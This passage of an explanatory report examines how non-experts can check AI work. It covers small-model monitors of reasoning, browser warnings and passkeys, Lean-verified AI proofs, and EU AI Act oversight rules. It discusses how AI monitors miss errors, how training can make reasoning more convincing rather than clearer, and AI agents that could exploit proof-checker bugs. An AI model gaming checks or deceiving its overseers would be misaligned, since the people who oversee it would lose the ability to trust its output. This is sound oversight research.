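Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether solutions were wrong. On maths problems, the small models raised fewer false objections to reasoning from the models that had scored well. On graduate-level science questions, that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. A maths solution contains most of what a reader needs to check it, but a solution in chemistry may depend on a fact the reader doesn't know. The same is probably true of human novices, although this study had no human readers.

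Inserted errors were also easier to catch than real ones. One small monitor checking GPT-OSS-120B's maths scored 0.83 when researchers had inserted the errors and 0.47 when GPT-OSS-120B had made them, on a measure that combines missed errors and false objections. The real errors came from problems that most models got wrong, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, experiments with inserted errors may overstate how well human readers would do with real ones.

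### Making the reasoning easier to check

Summaries give novices a version of the reasoning they can read, but novices must trust whoever or whatever wrote the summary to keep the step that matters, and a missing step is the fault people notice least. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), 43.6% of the answers people accepted after reading a summary were wrong, compared with 41.9% after reading the full reasoning. Out of every 100 answers, summary readers accepted about 33 right ones and 26 wrong ones, while readers of the full reasoning accepted about 37 right ones and 27 wrong ones. Summary readers were slightly less willing to accept an answer, but there was no sign that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

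People in the same study did better when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. Of the answers they accepted, the share that were wrong was lowest with this kind of explanation. It gives a novice at least one reason for doubt without their having to think of it, but they still depend on the model to raise the objection that matters.

Highlighting an agent's assumptions can turn a technical check into a question about the user's own circumstances. The aquarium agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. Anyone can say whether they live in Washington once they see the assumption. However, a short list of assumptions can falsely reassure users, because it looks the same whether the agent made few assumptions or left some out. Two participants in Microsoft's last study worried about this.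 *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighting the reasoning itself helped people recognise correct answers but could also make wrong answers persuasive.

AI monitors can reduce how much of a model's reasoning a novice has to read. Chen and colleagues tested the error detector in ReasonDiag on 13 long solutions, in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it flagged 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple prompt flagged 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct. As with a model-written critique, the novice must still decide which flags to believe, and must also trust the monitor about everything it leaves unflagged. Relying on the monitor would be safer if it caught what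 people miss, but the AI models that Park and colleagues tested were also much worse at finding omissions than contradictions or inventions.

Developers could also train models to write for weaker readers. Roytburg and colleagues discuss prover-verifier games, an earlier method from Kirchner and colleagues in which a weak model learns to reject wrong solutions from a stronger one. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that their measure could supplement this training by rewarding a model when a weaker one can complete its reasoning. If this worked for people, novices would get smaller steps and could check each one. But Roytburg and colleagues didn't train any models this way, and they caution that their results don't show that more helpful reasoning causes better monitoring.

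Training would also require the most trust, because readers would have to rely on the developer to have made the reasoning clearer, and not just more convincing to the model that scored it. Emmons and colleagues advise against using their own scores as a training target because the scores could then stop measuring what they were meant to. A developer could check for this by comparing how many errors people catch before and after the training, as Wen and colleagues did with RLHF. If readers rate the new text as clearer but find fewer of its errors, the training has made the problem worse.

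## Browser warnings and phishing protection

Web browsers used to show people evidence about a site's identity and leave them to interpret it, much as AI developers now do with a model's written reasoning. Most people couldn't use that evidence. Over nearly two decades, browser developers have moved much of the checking into software, although users still make some decisions.

### What the address bar was meant to show

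When a browser opens a page over HTTPS, it verifies the site's certificate and encrypts the connection so that others on the network can't read or alter the page. The padlock in the address bar meant that both steps had succeeded, not that the site was honest. Anyone who controls a web address can get a basic certificate for it quickly and cheaply, including a criminal whose address resembles a bank's. As with the icon on a signed photograph, users could easily mistake the padlock for an endorsement of the site.

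A business could buy an Extended Validation certificate, which linked its web address to a legal entity after days or weeks of checks. Browsers then displayed the entity's name and country beside the padlock. This could help customers only if they remembered which sites normally displayed a name, noticed when it was missing, and left because of it.

Even when a company name was shown, it could confuse users. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, give the example of the finance site mint.com, which appeared as "Intuit Inc." They also describe a researcher who registered a company called "Stripe, Inc.", the name of a well-known payments company, in a different US state and then obtained a certificate for that name.

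Reading the address takes some knowledge too. The owner of a domain can put almost anything in front of it, so `accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com` belongs to tinyurl.com and not to Google.

### Missing and misleading signals

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to log in several times and made each login look less safe than the one before. First they removed the padlock and the other signs of HTTPS. All 63 people whose responses they could confirm entered their passwords anyway.

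Next they put a maintenance notice in place of the picture that each customer had chosen when joining the bank's scheme. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without seeing their picture, but 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts logged in anyway. Finally, the researchers replaced the login page with a full-page warning from Internet Explorer 7, and only 8 of the 22 people using their own accounts continued.

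People playing a role with a test account took more risks, and 22 of 35 continued past the warning. Those whose instructions stressed keeping the password safe were no more careful than the rest. Patrick argues in *Commentary on new usable security research* that the study overestimates how often people ignore these signals in real life, because it neglects the psychology of taking part in research. Everyone also saw the three clues in the same order, so the first two may have made some people more suspicious before they saw the third. Still, the warning stopped many people who had not reacted to a missing padlock or picture.

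Thompson and colleagues tested the company name in ordinary use on a much larger scale. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from a random 1% of its users, and the researchers compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Both groups submitted forms on about 43.5% of their visits to the affected sites. When Chrome offered to fill in a saved credit card, users accepted 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without it. Among the 20 most popular sites with these certificates, visits clearly fell at only one.

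The sites were genuine, so people who carried on were right to. But a fake site with a convincing address would have looked the same to them, and they didn't become more cautious when the name disappeared. The experiment can't show whether a missing name would have made people look more closely at an address that was obviously wrong.

A survey in the same study suggests that many people would have missed the wrong address anyway. The researchers showed 1,180 people in the US a Google login page at the tinyurl.com address above and asked them to identify the website. 85% said it was Google, and 13% identified it by its real address. Seven designs for the address bar, most of which drew attention to the real domain, made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. Chrome removed the company name from the address bar later in 2019.

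### Warnings that block the page

A full-page warning doesn't depend on anyone noticing that something is missing. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how well such warnings worked, using 25.4 million of them recorded in Chrome and Firefox from people who shared usage data with the browsers' developers. The table shows how often people continued to the page despite the warning.

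| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning came from Google's Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites and were almost always right, so nearly everyone who saw one should have left the site. Certificate warnings often result from a mistake by the site's owner, so someone who clicked through may have judged correctly that there was no attack.

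The difference between the browsers' click-through rates also overstates the difference in people's caution. Firefox could stop warning a user who had already accepted a site's faulty certificate, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one such site at the warning but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through from two warnings (50%), and Chrome would record nine from ten (90%). Chrome users may also have stopped reading the warning because they saw it so often. Of those who clicked through its certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds.

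More skill may even have made some people less safe. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no special protection against a fake login page. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical users may feel more confident or more curious, which would leave them less protected than novices who simply obey the warning. But they didn't measure anyone's skill, and the pattern was reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, where Linux users clicked through 13.9% and Windows users 23.5%.

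Requiring more clicks to dismiss a warning did little to stop people from dismissing it. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet people dismissed Chrome's more often. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once whether to proceed and then make however many clicks are required.

Visual design had more effect. Google later redesigned the look of Chrome's certificate warning to steer people towards leaving, and the share who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points in a field experiment. The designers also wanted people to understand the warning but largely failed, which shows that people can be safer without knowing what the danger is.

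Users can't bypass some warnings. For certain important sites, including PayPal and Google's own, Chrome refused to open the page if the certificate was faulty. These cases made up 20% of its certificate warnings in 2013, and Akhawe and Felt left them out of the click-through rates. If we count them, people reached the page after about 56% of all these warnings (0.8 × 70.2%). Blocking the page protects even someone determined to continue, but if the site's owner has made an innocent mistake, it also locks customers out until the owner fixes it.

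### Encryption as the default

The padlock became less informative as encryption spread. By 2020, between 95% and 99% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. It makes more sense to mark the few pages that don't use it. In slides for their study, Thompson and colleagues compare this with a car, which has a "check engine" light but no "engine OK" light. The slides show Chrome removing the word "Secure" beside the padlock, with a plan to eventually remove the padlock too.

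In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). The setting had been optional since 2022. It applies to the first visit to any public site without HTTPS (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*).

This is a safe default, a setting that protects people who never make a choice. Before the change, someone who did nothing could end up on a page that others on the network could read or alter. Now the browser waits for the user's decision before loading such a page. The automated review of a coding agent's commands is also a safe default, since it protects users who never open the settings.

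People can still bypass the warning, as heise online's *Chrome to warn about HTTP connections by default from 2026* points out. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, most people are unlikely to see it often because Chrome doesn't keep asking about sites they have approved. That should limit the fatigue that Akhawe and Felt suspected. But an approval given on a safe home network may also cover a later visit from a café where someone is tampering with the connection.

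Website owners now do some of the work that users once had to do. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning for sites whose certificates depend on an older type of cryptographic key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Users don't need to know about the key, but site owners have to install new certificates in time. If many miss the deadline, people will see warnings on legitimate sites and may get into the habit of clicking through them.

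Users still have to decide whether an encrypted site is the one they think it is. Safe Browsing helps only if the site is already on its list, and a new phishing page may not be.

### Training people to spot phishing

Many employers train staff by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a page of advice to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health over eight months. The hospital randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

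On average, trained employees' click rate on the fake emails was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. In the study's model, which adjusts for other differences, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. The effect is statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to vacation policy. For the vacation message, 31.0% of the control group clicked, as did between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group.

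Such a small improvement matters even less when an attacker needs only one victim. Suppose each of 20 employees has a 10% chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82%.

Part of the problem is that few people took in the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than others assigned to that training, but people who finish a voluntary lesson may be more careful to begin with. Employees also had to take a longer security course every year, but those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before.

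The format also reaches only the people who click. About 10% of employees clicked in a typical exercise, but 56% clicked at least once during the eight months. Many people who looked skilled after a few months had not yet received an email that would fool them.

The study counted clicks, not stolen passwords, so some people who clicked might have stopped at the login page. It also covered only one organisation. But Ho and colleagues cite other randomised workplace studies that found little benefit or even some harm, and suggest that technical protections may be a better use of money.

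### How a passkey checks the address

A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that works only on the site where the user created it. It can be stored on a phone or computer, or in a password manager. A security key is a small separate device that does the same job. Logging in works like this:

1. When the user sets up a passkey, their device creates a pair of linked keys for that site. It gives the site the public key and keeps the private key secret, together with the site's domain.
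2. At each login, the site sends a new random string, called a challenge.
3. The browser reads the domain of the page that is asking, and the device looks for a passkey that belongs to it.
4. The user approves the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, or by touching the security key.
5. The device uses the private key to sign a message that covers both the challenge and the domain.
6. The site uses the public key to verify the signature, and confirms that the challenge and domain are correct.

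If a user opens the fake Google page from the survey, the browser reads its domain as tinyurl.com. The device has no passkey for that domain, so it signs nothing. The attacker could fetch a real challenge from Google and pass it to the fake page, but the browser won't let a page at tinyurl.com request a signature for google.com. This protects the login even if the user believes the page is genuine.

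A code sent by text message lacks this protection, because a user can type it into the fake page and the attacker can then enter it on the real one within seconds. A password manager gives partial protection, because it fills in a password only on the correct domain, but a user who thinks it has malfunctioned can still copy the password into the fake page by hand.

Ho and colleagues recommend hardware login devices and password managers for this reason, although they didn't test either and note that both have usability problems. Passkeys should protect users well against login theft through a fake page, almost regardless of their skill, because users no longer have to recognize the fake page, which is what training tries to teach.

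### Where people can still go wrong

Many sites that accept passkeys also accept passwords. An attacker can use a fake page to tell users that their passkey isn't working and ask for the password instead, so their protection again depends on noticing that the page is fake. The real site's operator can prevent this by turning passwords off, but then needs another way to let in people who have lost their devices.

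Some services copy passkeys between a person's devices, so the person can restore them on a new phone. The account that holds the copies needs strong protection. A security key usually can't be copied, so its owner needs a spare. Someone who has lost all their devices and keys may have to convince the company's support staff of their identity, and an attacker can phone the same staff and pretend to be the customer. An employee then does the checking instead of the customer. This is an improvement if the company gives its staff a strict procedure, such as a waiting period and a notice to the account's owner, but a poorly trained employee can undo the protection for any customer.

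Attackers can also cause harm without targeting the login. In a ClickFix attack, a web page tells visitors to fix a supposed problem by copying a harmful command and running it on their computer. *Google Hardens Chrome Against ClickFix Attacks, Insecure HTTP Connections* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Chrome added detection for these attacks in October 2026, along with AI analysis of suspicious sites. If the software misses an attack, or the user overrides the warning, a passkey won't stop the command from running.

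A passkey does not help when a caller persuades someone to send money. The victim logs in to the bank's real site, the passkey works as it should, and the payment goes to the criminal. There is no fake address for software to detect. The bank can hold an unusual payment and ask what it is for, but the caller may already have told the victim what to answer.

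## Proofs checked by computer

A passkey protects people who can't recognise a fake page, because the browser and device compare web addresses for them. Software can similarly check every step of a mathematical proof if someone writes the proof in a language the software can read. A person who couldn't follow the argument can then find out whether it holds.

Even experts need computers to help check proofs. No mathematician can personally verify every result they use, so they tend to rely on authors they know or journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

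In November 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem in optimization about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes with any number of dimensions. To get from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner along its edges, you have to cross at least three edges. The conjecture was that the number of edges you have to cross between the corners of a polytope that are farthest apart never grows faster than some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Kalai had tried to settle it in an online collaboration in 2010 (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, 2026). In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts writes that she hasn't looked at the proof but believes the result because it has a certificate from Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. She does research on this subject, so she could have tried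 to read the proof, but someone with no training in optimization could rely on the same certificate.

### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a formal statement and a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) gives the example `theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`. The statement is `2 = 2`, and `sorry` marks a gap where the proof should be, so this theorem is still unproved.

A finished proof is a proof term, an expression that combines assumptions and earlier theorems. Suppose `h` is a proof that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and `r` is a proof that it is raining. Then `h r` is a proof that the ground is wet. The software only has to confirm that `h` needs a proof of rain and that `r` is one. If `r` were a proof of snow, the software would reject the expression. The software can check every step of a long proof just as mechanically.

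People and AI models usually write short commands that tell Lean how to build the term. The software that carries out these commands is complicated and may have faults, but that doesn't matter much because a small trusted program, the kernel, checks the finished term.

Lean can also list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind a theorem. Most proofs use at most three standard ones, such as one that allows picking an element from any nonempty collection. An author could cheat by adding the desired theorem as an axiom and "proving" it in one line, but the list would show that axiom, along with any remaining `sorry`. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to inspect this list.

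The kernel can have bugs too, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner (2026), writing in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to. As a precaution, Lean's developers recommend exporting a proof and running it through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner has also written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

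Formal proofs used to take too much work for most results. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. It has therefore become more reasonable to ask for a formal proof before relying on a result.

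### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he made with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At 50 pages a day, they would take nearly 14 years to read.

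The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Lean's users confirmed a proof of the hypothesis in a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and several independent checkers accepted it. Running these checks takes some skill with computers but no knowledge of number theory.

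By contrast, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person in ordinary mathematical prose, appeared at about the same time. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. A non-expert could not easily have told whether those objections were right.

Checking a proof by computer can still need a lot of hardware. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

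### When 0 − 1 is 0

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Even simple arithmetic can behave differently from what the author expects. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0.

The statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n looks obvious but is false here, so no proof of it will pass. It holds for n = 5, where the left side is 4 + 1 = 5, but fails for n = 0, where 0 − 1 is defined as 0 and the left side is 0 + 1 = 1. The author will probably discover the problem while trying to prove the statement, and can fix it by requiring n to be at least 1 or by using integers, which include negative numbers.

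Buzzard gives a similar example in the Xena post. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but it is easy to write a version in Lean that also allows zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it.

A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because its proof will pass. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that customers can't overdraw their accounts. The programmer writes that b − w is at least 0 for any balance b and withdrawal w, both natural numbers. Lean accepts a one-line proof, since no natural number is below 0. But if a customer with £30 withdraws £100, the formula gives a new balance of 0, and the accounts don't record the other £70. The programmer should have proved that the program refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance. A novice who sees only that the proof passed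 can't tell that this was left unproved.

### Valid proofs of something else

A claimed proof that P = NP shows how valid computer-checked proofs can mislead people when their author is wrong about what they show. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The author published Lean code for a puzzle-solving method that combines clues, up to four pieces at a time. *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the code compiled, used only standard axioms and contained no `sorry`. But the theorems guaranteed an answer only if the limit of four could grow as large as each puzzle required, and that doesn't imply P = NP. When the auditors ran the method on some small puzzles that had no solution, it returned "UNDECIDED".

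Formal proofs can also cover less than the papers they accompany. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counted about 38, or 13%, in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. These cases show why a reader shouldn't treat Lean code as proof of everything in a paper. The 13% is not an error rate for AI translation into Lean, however, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and some of the formal versions were probably unfinished.

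The same caution applies to OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. The papers describe infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean proof establishes only one, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). One is enough to disprove the conjecture. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) notes that there were two lines of argument and only one had a Lean proof. Morrison helped develop the mathematics behind the other and joked that "maybe it is nonsense".

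Reading the formal statement can be a large job. In an AI-generated library, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that an AI proved it. This is reasonable evidence against a mistake that makes the statement false, but not against one that makes it too weak.

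Someone other than the prover can reduce this risk by fixing the statement in advance. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had reviewed it, so Alpöge couldn't adjust it to suit his proof. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI proofs, the organisers likewise review each new problem carefully, and software verifies the solutions. A non-expert then has to trust the people who reviewed the problem, but not the person or AI that solved it.

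### What experts added

In the same week as the Hirsch result, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The theorem implies that some formulas can't be calculated efficiently using only addition and multiplication. One example is the permanent of a table of numbers, which looks almost the same as the determinant. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a fast method for calculating the determinant of larger tables, but the number of steps needed for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

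Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's proof had about 73,000 lines of Lean and that no mathematician had checked it when it came out. The machine check could establish that the proof was valid, but not what it meant for other problems. Varun Kanade, an Oxford researcher cited by 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, said that settling P versus NP itself would take new mathematical methods.

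Experts also had to explain what the Hirsch result means in practice. The simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems such as scheduling deliveries, traditionally moves from corner to corner of a polytope, and some of those trips are now known to be extremely long. Huiberts gives two reasons why this shouldn't worry companies that rely on the method. The smallest example in OpenAI's proof has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real software doesn't follow the textbook method. For instance, it slightly changes the numbers in the problem, and she and her colleagues had already shown that a version of this trick makes the method run in polynomial time.

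Experts can also turn a valid proof into one that people can learn from. OpenAI's AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns pairs of points exactly one unit apart. Alon, Bloom and colleagues then verified a shorter version of the proof themselves and published it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, where they also traced its main ideas to earlier work.

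A written proof can contain mistakes even when its result has been formally proved. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) formalised the main results of a paper, found many errors and omissions in its written proofs, and corrected them in the Lean version.

### Checks that need little skill

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, argues that people can oversee AI without much competence only where there is an easy way to check its work. Students can confirm a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. But there is no such test for whether a population will grow exponentially or level off. Judging whether someone has chosen the right model takes about as much competence as choosing it, and sometimes more, because a plausible mistake can be harder to spot than to avoid.

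Osano also says that judging whether a proof step is valid takes real competence, and cites research in which undergraduates judged proofs by their format or apparent authority. Lean makes this check easy once the proof is written in a formal language. Unlike an AI judge, it isn't influenced by how convincing an argument sounds. People still need skill to choose the right statement to prove.

Some mathematical results are easy to check without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture was that a certain kind of formula can always be reversed. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a counterexample, published by Alpöge in 2026, that was short enough to fit in a social media post. Anyone who can put numbers into a formula can confirm that different inputs give the same output, so the formula can't be reversed. Checking the other condition, that a quantity called the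 Jacobian determinant always equals −2, takes some calculus or a computer algebra program.

Osano's argument is about teaching mathematics, and the paper doesn't measure how much skill different checks require. Some cases are also intermediate, since people sometimes judge better after hearing a debate, even when they couldn't have found the answer alone. But the argument gives a useful test for a proposed safeguard, which is whether a person can confirm the result without being able to produce it.

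### Software tests and specifications

Programs can have machine-checked proofs too, if someone can specify exactly what the program should do. Most developers rely on tests instead, which anyone can run. A developer might test a sorting program by confirming that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. If the program's only fault is that it deletes repeated numbers, it will pass this test and every other test without repeats.

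Adding random tests helps only if one of them triggers the fault. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, 100 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰). The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent (quoted in The Peterman Post). A proof, by contrast, covers every input the specification allows.

A proof can miss a fault in a program if the specification is incomplete. If the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be in ascending order, a program that turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 satisfies it, and so does one that always returns an empty list. The specification also has to require every number to appear as often in the output as in the input. Even then, it doesn't limit how long the program may take or forbid it from sending the list to someone else. Tests run the real program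 on a real computer, so they can reveal a crash or a delay that nobody thought to mention in the specification.

Ding and colleagues rank the evidence available to AI research systems in eight tiers. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. Human judgement and the opinions of AI models are near the bottom. Much of what people ask AI for can be checked only with evidence from those lower tiers. Software can confirm that the budget in a research plan adds up, but not that the experiment would answer the question or that the question is worth the money. Ding and colleagues cite a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell the system's correct results from its flawed ones.

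Personal advice and value judgements are harder still to specify. A hospital could have a machine-checked proof that its software always ranks patients by a severity score. Patients who know nothing about proofs could rely on it to ensure that nobody with a lower score is placed ahead of them. But the proof couldn't show that the score reflects how ill people are, or settle whether someone who has waited a year should go ahead of someone slightly sicker who arrived yesterday.

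## Laws that require competent overseers

When software can't confirm that a decision is right, lawmakers often require a person to oversee it. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have such rules for some AI-driven decisions, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The EU's AI Act also requires the overseer to be competent, but its main oversight duties don't apply yet, and it doesn't specify how to measure competence.

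### What providers and employers must do

The oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses people for loans. Ordinary chatbots and coding agents aren't on the list, so these duties wouldn't cover most people who approve an agent's commands.

Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants, and a personnel officer oversees it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, the business that supplies the software, must design it so that the officer can understand what it does well and badly, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its rankings, override them and stop it safely. The officer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider can build the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the employer to put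 in place.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer, as a deployer (an organisation that uses the system), to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The employer must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

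This wording sensibly separates authority from skill. But Article 26 also leaves employers free to organise their own resources and doesn't define "necessary".

### Two people for a face match

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

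The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Article 14 requires them to verify the match "separately", but doesn't expressly require the organisation to hide the first person's answer from the second. The second person may add little to the check if they see "match confirmed" before looking at the photographs.

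The two-person requirement also has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers can remove it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can have severe consequences. Police still face other limits. For example, when they search recorded footage for a suspect, they can't make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output.

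### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the oversight duties would have begun for uses such as hiring.

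| Duty | Start date |
| --- | --- |
| AI literacy, for any AI system (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, weakened on 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, only the literacy duty applies. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they needn't "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. A company that runs a suitable course could therefore comply even if some of its staff learn little from it. Lawmakers cited the burden on businesses, particularly small ones, as the reason for the change.

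Some systems may never come under the oversight rules. If a hiring tool reaches the market in November 2027 and its design never changes significantly, the provider can keep selling the same model without meeting them, and employers who use it are exempt too. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities don't get this permanent exemption, but they have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

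Product rules may also replace parts of Article 14. The Commission can limit how Article 14 applies to a regulated product if other EU law gives at least equivalent protection. AI in machinery moves to separate machinery rules, which must include corresponding requirements by 2 August 2028.

### No test, detection rate or workload limit

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a competence test, a minimum detection rate or a limit on workload. If the personnel officer has four hours to review 400 rankings, she has 36 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that she lacks the "necessary support", or that nobody could oversee the system effectively at that speed. The employer could reply that she has completed the provider's course and has a button to override the ranking.

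EU law is more specific about airport security than about overseeing AI. Under rules adopted in 2015, people who screen cabin bags should not normally review X-ray images for more than 20 minutes without a break, and X-ray operators must recertify at least every three years. Such rules are easier to write because screening bags is a narrower task than overseeing AI, but they show that lawmakers can regulate attention as well as training.

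Without similar detail for AI, companies may document oversight instead of testing it. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that teams often cite an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned competent overseers. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person notices errors.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to assess compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure how often they catch errors and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an arrangement can pass it and still not work. Watching overseers at work is more informative, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another.

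They suggest combining a checklist with live tests, which would be used where the checklist leaves doubt. It would be safer to also test some workplaces that pass the checklist easily, since a workplace can get a perfect result even if its overseer approves everything. The details could come from technical standards or from the Commission's guidelines, which must now cover Article 26 as well as Article 14.

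### Whether judges make good overseers

AI systems that help judges decide cases can also be high-risk. Judges seem obvious candidates to oversee them because they have legal training, authority and experience weighing evidence.

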